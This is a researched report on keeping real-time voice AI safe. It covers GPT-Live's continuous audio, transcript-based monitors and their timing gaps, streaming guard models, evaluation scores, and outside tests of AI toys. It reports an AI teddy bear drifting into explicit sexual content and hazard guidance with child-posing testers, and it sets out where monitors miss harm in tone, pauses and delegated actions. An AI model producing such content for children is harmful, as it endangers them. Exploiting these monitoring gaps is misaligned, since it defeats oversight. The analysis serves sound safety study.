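To check GPT-4o's replies for harmful content, OpenAI converted its existing text tests into synthetic speech. The model avoided unsafe replies in 99 percent of the text tests and 100 percent of the audio tests, and avoided needless refusals in 89 and 91 percent, respectively. Spoken input therefore didn't seem to make its safety training less effective, at least when the speech was clear.

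Real speech is often less clear. Testers noticed that GPT-4o's safety behavior got worse with poor sound quality, background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted it. OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal and gave no figures. A driver could cause the problem accidentally by having the radio on, or an attacker could alter the audio to cause it.

The safeguards also relied heavily on transcripts. OpenAI ran its text classifier on what the user and the model said, and blocked replies in the most serious categories. A stricter filter blocked the reply if the user's words were erotic or violent. OpenAI had not designed that filter to catch moans, screams or gunshots, although there was some evidence that the model refused to make sound effects.

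### Why the pause disappeared

In May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for developers to use in their own apps. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) explains that classifiers monitor the model's conversations, and that the system can halt a conversation if they detect a breach of the rules on harmful content. Developers can add their own checks. The announcement doesn't report how many conversations were halted, how quickly, or what share of the halts were mistakes.

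Models in OpenAI's Realtime series work in turns, so an operator can check the user's complete question before the reply begins. The server signals when it has finished generating a reply, and the user's device may still have a second of speech left to play at that point, according to OpenAI's migration guide for developers. The operator may therefore have a moment to check the complete reply before the user hears the end of it.

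GPT-Live has no such signal. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes OpenAI's change from earlier systems, which used a turn detector, a small model that guessed when the user had finished. The main model could start work only after that guess. If the guess came too early, the AI interrupted the user, and if it came too late, the conversation dragged.

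OpenAI removed the turn detector from GPT-Live's audio path. Sound now flows into and out of the voice model continuously. Many times a second, the model's output determines whether it talks, waits, interrupts or passes a task to another model. The voice model can say "mhmm" while the user is still speaking.

Suppose a user says, "I want to surprise my sister," pauses, and adds, "by getting into her email." A turn-based system that waited long enough would have the whole request before it replied. GPT-Live might say "That's sweet" during the pause. A check on the first half would correctly find nothing wrong, and the AI would already have sounded encouraging before the user finished.

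The AI's own speech raises a similar problem. At 150 words a minute, the AI speaks five words every two seconds. If the system needs one second to transcribe a harmful phrase, judge it and stop the audio, the user hears the phrase and two or three more words. If it waits for a 20-second answer to end, the user hears all 50 words.

OpenAI could restore the pause by delaying every reply, but it built GPT-Live to remove such delays. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article about the launch, reports that people preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode about 76 percent of the time in OpenAI's own comparisons. A safety check that slowed conversations again would lose some of that advantage.

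### Turning overlapping speech into messages

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live doesn't specify how much speech each live check covers. Uberti and Malkani partly answer this by explaining that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work with separate messages from the user and the AI, so a server has to divide the continuous conversation into messages.

The server uses partial transcripts and timing to work out who is mainly speaking. The newest message is provisional, and its words, timing and speaker can change as more sound arrives. Once someone has been speaking for long enough, the server makes the message final. OpenAI shows a provisional version of the conversation on screen and keeps a final version as the record.

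Uberti and Malkani don't specify which version the safety checks use. The provisional version is available sooner but contains more mistakes. If a user reads out a threatening letter while the AI is also talking, the server might briefly attribute the threat to the AI. Waiting for the final version would avoid some of these errors, but by then the conversation would have moved on.

Short acknowledgments are a harder problem. If the AI says "mm hmm" or "okay" while the user is talking, the server doesn't necessarily treat it as a separate message, which makes the transcript easier to read. But if a user is explaining why they plan to stop taking their medication, an "okay" halfway through could sound like approval. A reviewer who saw only the messages might not know that the AI had said "okay", or which of the user's words it seemed to approve.

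Developers who use GPT-Live in their own apps receive a stream of transcript fragments for each speaker, with approximate start and end times, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*. One example fragment, "What is", covers a fifth of a second. The stream doesn't mark the end of a turn, so the developer's software has to collect enough fragments to judge.

OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) nevertheless advertises built-in turn detection. Even if that works well, it can't fully replace the old signal. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* warns that the AI may pause while still composing an answer, so silence doesn't prove the answer is complete.

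### After a flag

GPT-Live's responses to a flag range from steering the AI to ending the call, and in conversations about self-harm they can include offering a crisis helpline. The harm done by a false alarm depends partly on which response follows. If the system steers an innocent conversation, the user may notice only an oddly cautious answer. If it hangs up on someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts, it could leave that person feeling rejected. Ending a call about making a weapon, by contrast, may keep dangerous information from the caller.

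OpenAI has additional monitors for biological and chemical threats. These monitors can interrupt or end a call, and the company may give repeat offenders worse service or act against their accounts. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that GPT-Live on its own could not plausibly reach its "High" risk level for these threats. The more capable model it consults in the background is a greater concern.

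Stopping the AI's speech doesn't stop work already under way. Suppose a user asks a voice assistant to send an abusive email, and the assistant passes the job to a background model. A check on the transcript then triggers an instruction to refuse. The assistant may apologize and go quiet while the background model sends the email. In its guide to delegation, OpenAI tells developers to block the action separately. Developers can stop the email if they catch it in time, but they can't retract anything the user has already heard.

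Long conversations create another difficulty. The developer version of GPT-Live can hold 128,000 tokens of conversation and instructions. When more than 90 percent of that capacity is used, the system starts a replacement copy of the voice model. The replacement receives the developer's original instructions but at most 8,192 tokens of history, which may include a summary of older messages.

OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details. If a user mentioned an overdose an hour earlier and the summary left it out, the new copy could treat a question about painkillers as routine. OpenAI advises developers to keep important facts in their own software. A safety monitor would also need its own record of those facts, or it could lose the same context as the model.

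### How OpenAI tested GPT-Live's replies

OpenAI compared GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of difficult prompts. The first came from real conversations that users had agreed to share, and OpenAI had taken steps to remove personal information from them. For the second, OpenAI wrote prompts based on its safety policies and turned them into synthetic speech, which let it cover situations that are rare in real conversations.

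The first table compares the larger models, with 1.00 as a perfect score.

| Larger models | Advanced Voice Mode, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | Advanced Voice Mode, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
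| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The second compares the smaller "mini" versions.

| Smaller models | Advanced Voice Mode mini, real prompts | GPT-Live-1 mini, real prompts | Advanced Voice Mode mini, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1 mini, synthetic prompts |
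|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Mental health | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Personal data | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.80 | 0.96 |

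The scores rate the safety of the model's replies. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* mistakenly describes them as the share of harmful content that GPT-Live flagged. A self-harm score of 0.96 suggests that about 4 percent of replies fell short on a difficult test. It doesn't measure the recall of the monitors that watch the conversation.

GPT-Live improved most on illicit behavior, where the larger model's shortfall on real prompts fell from 26 percent to 3 percent. It also did much better on self-harm in both tests. The choice of prompts probably exaggerates some of these improvements, because OpenAI built the first set around cases where Advanced Voice Mode had not given ideal replies.

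Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, with only ten failures in common. On a test made up of the first model's 100 failures, the first model would score zero and the second 0.90, although the two are equally safe. The bias in OpenAI's test must be much smaller, since Advanced Voice Mode scored as high as 0.96. OpenAI used the latest version of the older model, which may have fixed some of the original failures.

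That bias makes the result for emotional reliance more worrying. The prompts should have favored GPT-Live-1, yet its score fell from 0.88 to 0.82. OpenAI calls this a slight regression that isn't statistically significant. If OpenAI scored each reply as either acceptable or not, a six-point fall would normally be significant with about 270 prompts, so the test probably used fewer. With 200 prompts, the results would be compatible with anything from a 13-point fall to a one-point rise.

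Emotional reliance means depending on the AI for companionship or support in an unhealthy way. During testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI had already heard users say things like "This is our last day together." GPT-Live is more pleasant to talk to, which could strengthen such attachments. Its score on the synthetic prompts rose from 0.72 to 0.91, but OpenAI acknowledges that good results on clear, invented cases may not carry over to real conversations, which are often longer and more ambiguous. The company planned to keep measuring emotional reliance after launch.

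The smaller model deserves as much attention as the larger one, because free users get it by default. On real prompts, it scored 0.78 for emotional reliance and 0.84 for mental health, meaning that more than one reply in five fell short in the first category and about one in six in the second. These rates apply only to the difficult test, because OpenAI didn't weight the prompts by how often people say such things.

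### Testing a conversation without turns

Both tests score the model's response to a prompt, which suits a model that takes turns. Neither separately scores how GPT-Live responds when someone talks over it, changes a request halfway through or pauses before the important word. The GPT-4o card identified interruptions as a weakness, and they are a normal part of full-duplex conversation.

It is also unclear whether GPT-Live received the real users' audio or only a transcript. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and then evaluated that response. If GPT-Live received only the transcript, the first test could not show whether it responds properly to a frightened or slurred voice. OpenAI does say that the model received audio for the synthetic prompts, but a synthetic voice may not sound frightened.

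OpenAI did test some of this in red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Its testers tried altered audio, childlike voices, impersonation, scams and manipulation, among other things. They worked without the live monitors, so they were testing the model's own training. They began with a version that had no safety training and did two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. Early results led the company to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

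OpenAI concluded that its fixes were robust, but it published no scores from the red teaming, and the card doesn't give the number of testers. For GPT-4o, OpenAI had reported more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages.

A better test would use the same prompts under different conditions. OpenAI could play 1,000 prompts in clear audio, then with traffic noise, then with a user who interrupts the answer. If the self-harm score fell from 0.96 to 0.85 when the user interrupted, the company would know that the interruption caused the drop. The test should also score the model's short acknowledgments, since "yeah" can be a dangerous reply even if the full answer that follows is careful.

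### Delays, false alarms and human reviewers

The GPT-Live card doesn't report how quickly the monitors detect unsafe speech, how much they miss or how often they interrupt harmless conversations. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much harmful speech users hear.

Suppose GPT-Live-1 gives unsafe replies in 40 of 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm, in line with its score of 0.96. If the monitors stop 30 of those replies early, ten users hear the whole reply, compared with 30 users if the monitors stop only ten. OpenAI published an estimate of how often the model gives unsafe replies, but how many of them the monitors stop is just as important to the person listening.

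OpenAI evidently considered false alarms in 2024, when it published the precision of its voice classifier and admitted that it sometimes disconnected conversations needlessly. The newer card has no equivalent figures, even for voice imitation. In it, OpenAI reports that GPT-Live already followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation by default.

OpenAI applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement systems to GPT-Live as to its text models. Reviewers may therefore read transcripts, but the GPT-Live system card doesn't explain how long a review takes or whether anyone also listens for tone of voice, which a transcript loses.

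OpenAI had a way to measure some of this before the launch. Uberti and Malkani describe a silent trial in which OpenAI sent a small share of real voice conversations to both Advanced Voice Mode and GPT-Live, while users heard only the older model. The trial exposed technical problems, such as delays under heavy load.

OpenAI could use a similar trial to measure the monitors. The monitors would run on real speech and record what they would have flagged, without interrupting anyone. Reviewers could then check a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations from users who had agreed to it. This would work well for the user's side of the conversation but less well for GPT-Live's replies, because the user would be responding to Advanced Voice Mode. After a minute or so, the conversation might differ from the one the user would have had with GPT-Live.

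OpenAI's published tests compare GPT-Live only with its predecessor, not with other companies' models such as Google's Gemini Live, which also offers continuous conversation. The tests can show that ChatGPT's voice mode has improved, but not whether it is safer than its competitors.

### GPT-Live after its launch

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID, a hidden watermark, to supported audio from GPT-Live so that its public verification tool can recognize recordings as AI-generated. The newsletter Handy AI's *Model Drop* had reported that audio from GPT-Realtime-2 had no watermark when that model came out in May. A watermark could help expose a fake recording afterward, but it doesn't warn the person on the phone during the call.

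OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September. The announcement reports a 30-point improvement over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on a test of full-duplex conversation, which covers features such as pauses and interruptions. The announcement includes no safety scores. Other businesses can now use the model to answer telephone calls, so some people who talk to it will never have chosen to use ChatGPT.

These businesses may also have less evidence to review after a complaint, because OpenAI leaves recording storage off by default and the recordings are available for only 30 days. Developers who turn it on can save the caller on one stereo channel and the AI on the other. That would make it easy to tell who said what even when both were speaking, which Discord's volunteers often couldn't do.

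A newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, has powered ChatGPT Voice for Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October. 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI opened it to developers on 20 November, Beijing time. The new model recognizes letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it, so the July scores may not apply to the model those subscribers now use.

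Voice imitation has also become harder to define. ChatGPT had nine approved voices when GPT-Live launched, and developers can now choose from many more. With permission, they can create a custom voice from an approved recording of a real person. In 2024, a classifier could treat any voice that didn't match a preset as a fault. Now a copy of a real person's voice may be legitimate in one company's app and an impersonation in another's, and no one can tell from the sound alone who gave permission.

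## Checking an AI's words before they are spoken

Roblox's classifier judges up to 15 seconds of speech at a time, after other players have heard it. An operator of spoken AI can act earlier if the AI writes its reply as text before converting it to sound. Software can write much faster than people talk, so the text of a sentence may be complete several seconds before the user hears the end of it.

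### How much time a check has

An AI speaking at 150 words a minute takes eight seconds to say a 20-word sentence. A language model that writes 50 words a second finishes the same sentence in 0.4 seconds. If the model writes the next sentence while the user listens to the current one, 7.6 seconds remain to check it before it is spoken.

Nothing is playing before the opening sentence, so the user waits in silence while the model writes it and the guard model checks it. If the check takes a tenth of a second, the wait is half a second, plus the time for speech recognition and speech synthesis. A short opening reduces the wait, since five words take only a tenth of a second to write. They then play for two seconds, which gives the system time to write and check the next sentence.

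For later sentences, the time left for a check depends on the number of words *n*, the speaking speed *s* and the writing speed *g*:

$$\text{time left} = \frac{n}{s} - \frac{n}{g}$$

| Words generated per second | Time to generate 20 words | Time left for a check |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| 10 | 2 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 6.7 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
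| 2.5 | 8 seconds | None |

A model that generates audio directly, at close to speaking speed, is near the bottom of this table. Its operator could still check each sentence before playing it, but every reply would then begin with about eight seconds of silence.

Some speech models generate text and sound almost together. One part, the Thinker, writes the reply, and another, the Talker, voices it. In the version that *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) describes, the Talker converts each token of text to speech as soon as the Thinker produces it. A guard model therefore has very little time to read the text before it is spoken, unless the operator holds it back.

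The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose Talker received the Thinker's internal representations as well as its text. A filter that rewrote a dangerous sentence would have changed only the text, so the original could still have influenced the speech. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) explains that the next version removed this link, partly so that safety filters could act on the text before the Talker voiced it.

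### Five ways to check a reply

The safest method is to check the whole reply before playing any of it. OpenAI's Guardrails software does this by default, according to its developer guide, *Streaming vs Blocking*. The user hears nothing that the check catches, but even at 50 words a second, a 200-word reply takes four seconds to write, which is a long silence in a conversation. Developers can instead release the reply while the checks run, but OpenAI warns that users may then briefly see prohibited content.

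Checking sentence by sentence shortens the wait. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that does this for text. The system holds new words in a hidden buffer until a sentence is complete. The guard then checks that sentence together with everything before it, while the main model continues generating text. The system releases the sentence only if it passes.

Each check took 36 milliseconds on average. The test replies had about 16 short pieces each, so pausing the main model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds. Running the checks while the model wrote the next piece added only 36 milliseconds for most of the speeds tested. With this method, a listener can hear the sentences before the one that triggers the stop. These may include a harmful sentence if the guard detects the danger only when it checks the next one.

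Another method divides the reply into overlapping windows. In an example from NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, the software checks 200 tokens at a time and keeps 50 earlier tokens for context, so it can catch a violation that starts in one window and ends in the next. A larger window gives the check more context but takes longer to fill. The software in this example sends text to the user before checking it. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 200 tokens would be about 150 words, or about a minute of speech.

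A guard model can also check every token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, which flags a reply when it judges two tokens in a row to be unsafe or controversial. If the system plays words as soon as the model generates them, the listener may hear most of a harmful phrase before the guard flags it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) suggests holding back the piece of text that would complete a violation. The method is guaranteed to work only for a narrow set of rules that the operator has spelled out, and it can't recognize a paraphrase.

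Finally, an observer can run in parallel with the conversation. *How to build a background observer for voice AI guardrails* (Parmelee, 2026) gives developers an example from LiveKit, a voice software company. A larger, slower model reads the caller's last ten turns. If it detects a threat or an emergency, it adds an instruction that the speaking model follows on its next turn. The observer never interrupts, and it ignores the AI's own replies, which Parmelee considers unnecessary to monitor, so a harmful reply would play to the end.

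An observer could also read the replies and cut off the sound, as GPT-Live's monitors can, but the listener would hear whatever played while the observer was deciding.

The table below compares the methods for a 200-word reply in 20-word sentences, with a harmful phrase at words 46 to 50. It assumes that every method recognizes the complete phrase, that the observer takes two seconds, and that every other check takes a tenth of a second. It leaves out speech synthesis time.

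| Method | Text at 50 words a second: silence at the start | Heard before the stop | Audio at speaking speed: silence at the start | Heard before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 4.1 seconds | Nothing | 80.1 seconds | Nothing |
| Each sentence, held until it passes | 0.5 seconds | 2 harmless words | 8.1 seconds | 40 harmless words |
| 150-word windows, played at once | Almost none | 8 harmless words | Almost none | 150 words, including the phrase |
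| Every token, played at once | Almost none | 3 harmless words | Almost none | 50 words, including the phrase |
| Observer that interrupts | Almost none | 8 harmless words | Almost none | 55 words, including the phrase |

With the fast text model, every method catches the phrase before the user hears it, because the model writes the phrase within a second and the speech takes another 17 seconds to reach it. On a screen, all 150 words would have appeared before the window check ran. The delay in speech protects the user as long as the application discards the unplayed audio when a flag arrives. NVIDIA lets developers decide how to respond to a flag.

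If the harmful phrase were the first five words of the reply, the observer would be too late, because the user would hear all five in two seconds. When audio is generated at speaking speed, the system can keep the user from hearing the phrase only by delaying its speech, which leaves the user waiting in silence.

Writing ahead also complicates the record of a conversation. If a guard stops a reply after eight spoken words, the system may already have written 150. Reviewers need to know where the audio stopped, or they could think the AI said things that nobody heard.

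### Predicting harm before it appears

Qwen3Guard-Stream looks for the point where a reply becomes unsafe. To create its training data, its developers had several language models continue each harmful reply from every token. A token became a candidate if at least 85 percent of the continuations from it were unsafe or controversial. A larger model then judged the text up to that token, without considering what might follow. The first token to fail both tests became the boundary, and the developers labeled it and everything after it unsafe.

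*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, a guard model that instead estimates how harmful the rest of a reply is likely to be. In the paper's example, a reply begins, "To build a bomb, first you must". A boundary detector may still classify this as safe because it contains no instructions. StreamGuard should give it a high score because most of the likely endings are dangerous.

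The training target for each partial reply is an average:

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O\left(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, \tilde{y}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here *x* is the user's request, *y*≤*t* is the reply up to token *t*, and each *ỹ* is one of *M* possible continuations. *O* is a judge's score for the completed reply, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The researchers had four language models write four continuations each. If the judge scored 12 of the 16 completed replies 1 and the rest 0, the target would be 0.75. In use, StreamGuard flags scores above 0.5 by default and, like Qwen3Guard-Stream, requires two flags in a row.

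StreamGuard has learned to predict the average directly, so it doesn't write any continuations during a conversation. This lets the guard models in the study decide in 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, while saying one word at 150 words a minute takes 400 milliseconds.

The requests and replies for training came from the public collections WildGuardTrain, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and BeaverTails. The judge was a version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete replies, so StreamGuard may have learned some of the judge's mistakes.

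In their main test of timing, Kavumba and colleagues used 813 unsafe replies from Qwen3Guard's developers, whose annotators had marked the earliest unsafe sentence in each. A flag was on time if it came before that sentence ended. The table compares the largest version of each model, with Qwen3Guard-Stream on its strict setting. The last row comes from a separate test of harmless replies that contain alarming words.

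| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Flagged late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Harmless replies flagged | 4.5% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 replies, compared with 64 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The last row is important because every reply in the timing test was unsafe, so a program that flagged everything at the first word would have scored 100 percent. Among the mid-sized models, StreamGuard also missed fewer unsafe replies but wrongly flagged more harmless ones, 6.0 percent compared with 4.9 percent.

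These tests used text, and "on time" is a lenient standard for speech. A flag at the 19th word of a 20-word sentence counts as on time, but a user who hears words as the model generates them would already have heard almost all of it. If the system holds each sentence until it passes the check, the same flag keeps the user from hearing any of it.

In 91 percent of the test replies, the marked sentence was the first one. The test is therefore well suited to the hardest moment in a spoken reply, the start, when no earlier speech is playing while the check runs. It is less informative about replies that start well and gradually become dangerous.

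Other guard models also have to judge unfinished replies. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) found that guards trained on complete replies did worse on partial ones. Its monitor, trained on both, nearly matched the accuracy of a full check after reading an average of 18 percent of the reply. In a 200-word reply, that would be 36 words, or more than 14 seconds of speech. *FreoStream* (2026) is also designed to compensate for the text a guard hasn't yet received.

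None of these studies measured what a listener would hear. Yu and colleagues point out that their method depends on punctuation, while harm in audio can build continuously without a clear sentence boundary. A guard for directly generated speech would need another way to divide the speech, such as by pauses, but people sometimes pause in the middle of a thought.

### Harmless words in a harmful voice

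A text check can assess the words, but not how the AI will say them. "I know where you live" could be a reassuring remark from a delivery service or a threat, depending partly on the voice. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, found that developers usually tested their models for toxic speech by examining transcripts. It noted that few researchers had studied harm that the words alone don't convey, such as toxic sarcasm.

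Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, collected 32,561 English clips. In 6,728 of them, annotators considered the words harmless but the sound toxic. Many of these clips were synthetic. The researchers had GPT-4o write emotionally charged sentences with no explicit harm in the text, then used character voices to make them sound frightening, sexual or otherwise harmful. So a synthetic voice can turn an acceptable script into harmful speech.

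The clips don't show how often a voice assistant does this by accident, because the researchers chose voices likely to produce it. They also found that only sarcasm, horror and sexual content were consistently toxic through sound alone, so a text check may miss much less in other categories, such as political extremism.

Research on human speech also suggests that analyzing sound helps detect toxic speech. *ToxicTone* (2025) reports that detectors for Mandarin did significantly better using text with acoustic and emotional features than using text alone.

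Some harms depend on both the voice and the words. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) gives the example of sexual content in a child's voice. The system it describes has one part that detects features such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or a scream, and another that transcribes the speech and checks the text. A rule can block speech only when both parts score above a threshold, so a child's voice reading a story would pass, but sexual content in the same voice would not.

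On the researchers' own speech test, AudioGuard labeled 83 percent of clips correctly, compared with 36 percent for Google's Gemini 3 and 29 percent for OpenAI's GPT-Audio. A label counted as correct only if the model got both the sound and the content right. The researchers built the test around AudioGuard's categories and kept only unsafe clips that transcript checks had missed. On four existing tests, AudioGuard's lead over Gemini 3 was only one to six percentage points.

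AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per clip. An operator could fit this check into a system that writes text before synthesizing speech. If the synthesizer needs 1.6 seconds to produce an eight-second sentence, then writing, synthesis and the audio check would take about 3.4 seconds. The system could do this while the previous eight-second sentence plays, but the user would notice the silence before the first sentence.

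A tone can also be wrong without being toxic. *EmoS* (2026), a framework for testing emotional intelligence in speech models, marks a model down for refusing a request in a cheerful voice. In a conversation about a bereavement or an overdose, a cheerful voice could seem mocking even though the transcript would look considerate.

Checking the AI's reply may also require listening to the user. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) includes a case in which a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. Instructions that are fine for an adult could lead a child to climb on a chair and touch a hot bulb. A guard that reads only the text of the question and answer would miss this risk because the text doesn't show that the speaker is a child. The same benchmark tests whether a model detects other people nearby, since it could be unwise to read out a medical result in front of them.

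A transcript can miss harm even when the harm is in the words. This is a particular problem for models that generate audio directly, because the operator may have to transcribe their speech before checking it. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) took 100 safe synthetic conversations and made 24,000 versions, each with one unsafe turn. They asked AI models to rate the safety of each conversation from 0 to 1.

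With perfect transcripts, the text model LLaMA lowered its rating by an average of at least 0.46 at every level of severity. With transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper, that minimum fell to 0.28, even though the better version of Whisper got only about 2 percent of words wrong in the unsafe turns. The researchers suggest that the errors sometimes included the few words that reveal the danger.

Adding the sound did not reliably solve this. One audio model was most sensitive to harm when it received only sound, while another was least sensitive under the same condition. An operator would need to test the particular model, because a model that receives a speaker's tone may not use it well.

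### When a check stops a harmless reply

When a check wrongly blocks a sentence in speech, the user hears the voice stop and may think the call has dropped or that they have said something wrong. On a screen, software can replace the blocked sentence, and the user may hardly notice.

An interruption can also change the meaning of a safe sentence. "You can take another dose, but only after eight hours" is useful advice for some medicines. If the guard reacts to "another dose" and cuts the sound there, the user hears the permission without the warning. Holding each sentence until it passes the guard's check prevents this, because the user hears either the whole sentence or none of it.

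The false-stop rates in the text studies are too high for ordinary conversation. SentGuard wrongly flagged an average of 7.4 percent of safe replies across five tests, ranging from about 4 to 15 percent. If that average applied to everyday speech and the errors were independent, 79 percent of harmless 20-reply conversations would have at least one false stop. The tests contain many deliberately difficult cases, so the real rate should be lower. But even one false stop in 1,000 replies would affect about 2 percent of these conversations.

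Checking every token gives the guard many more chances to make a mistake. A 200-word reply has about 267 tokens. If each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a false flag, 23 percent of harmless replies would get at least one. Requiring two flags in a row would reduce that to fewer than one reply in 3,000. As with repeated flags on Roblox, the real benefit is smaller because errors cluster. Waiting for the second token adds only about 0.3 seconds of speech.

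If harm is rare, most flags would be wrong, as in voice chat. If 100 of every 100,000 replies were unsafe and StreamGuard performed as well as it did in its tests, it would stop 95 unsafe replies and nearly 4,500 harmless ones.

A second, slower check could remove many of these errors. If it cleared 95 percent of the false flags and kept 95 percent of the correct ones, about 90 correct stops and 225 false ones would remain. With a fast text model, the user wouldn't notice a two-second review of a flagged sentence, because the previous sentence would still be playing.

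The guard's verdict can fall between playing and stopping. Qwen3Guard-Stream has a "controversial" label for content that may be acceptable in some settings, and SentGuard has an "uncertain" label that can prompt closer monitoring. An operator could let an uncertain sentence about medication play in a service for nurses but send it for a second check in an app for teenagers.

When a sentence fails the check, the operator can have the AI finish speaking the last approved sentence and continue with a safer one. A game company can mute a player but can't replace the player's words. The AI's new sentence also needs checking, but if the model is writing well ahead of the speech, the user may hear nothing unusual. If the first sentence fails, the AI could fill the gap with a brief "Let me think about that", though users would soon tire of it if the guard raised many false alarms.

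## Talking toys and teenage users: who reports the harm

Some harmful sentences will get through even if a guard model checks every sentence before an AI speaks it, and somebody has to notice them. A bystander in a game lobby can report abuse, but a person talking to an AI is often alone with it, and a child may not realize that anything is wrong. In two recent cases, outside testers pretending to be young users found problems with a talking teddy bear and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

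### An hour with a teddy bear

The Singapore company FoloToy sells Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a microphone and speaker inside. A child holds down a button in the bear's paw to talk, and a commercial language model composes the answer. In 2025 the default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma and three other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer group. One of the four toys couldn't stay online long enough to be fully tested.

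The testers asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour. They also said they had to leave, to see whether the toys would discourage them. The same question could get different answers on different occasions, so Murray and colleagues present what they heard as a sample, which can't show how often a child would hear such things.

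In short conversations, Kumma usually gave a little information and then changed the subject. When a tester asked about cocaine, it explained that the drug was harmful and suggested talking about something fun. But it also told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When they switched the bear to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match, but added that matches were for grown-ups.

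Kumma's safeguards became much weaker in longer conversations. One tester talked about the cartoon Peppa Pig and innocent ideas for a date, then mentioned "kink". Kumma described several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations of up to an hour, it became more explicit and raised role-play scenarios between adults and children that the tester hadn't mentioned.

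Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. Still, one word was enough to start the bear, and children repeat words they don't understand. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. The other two toys did better. Miko 3, a small robot, forgot most of what a user had just told it, so testers couldn't lead it gradually toward a forbidden subject. Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio, refused to discuss weapons even during a game about Norse warriors.

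A talking toy is easier to overhear than a chat on a phone, so a parent in the next room could take the place of the missing bystander. But a parent might have heard a toy bear speak fairly politely for the first five minutes and then stopped listening.

Kumma's owners had little other information. FoloToy advertised a dashboard for monitoring the child's experience, but the testers found nothing there about how a child had used the toy. Miko's app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers had used the robot for more than an hour. Curio gave parents full transcripts almost immediately. None of the toys alerted parents when a conversation turned to a worrying subject.

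### What happened to Kumma

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later for violating its policies, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and told PIRG it was auditing the safety of all its products. Futurism's *Bear Market* reports that the toys soon returned to the company's online store. AFP found Kumma there at the same price, with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

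PIRG tested the bear again in December and found that it no longer discussed kink or taught children how to light matches. According to Combs (2025), PIRG said this was because FoloToy had changed the toy after its audit. But fixing two well-publicized failures doesn't necessarily make an hour-long conversation safe, and Kumma may have had a different model by then. Testers would have to repeat the long conversations and try new subjects to find out whether the bear was safer overall.

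OpenAI told PIRG that it monitored its services for violations. GPT-4o generated the explicit replies from FoloToy's teddy bear, yet OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published them. OpenAI's software may have missed the conversations, or it may have flagged them and no one acted. A model supplier may also be unable to tell a child's teddy bear from an adult's app unless the toy maker identifies the product.

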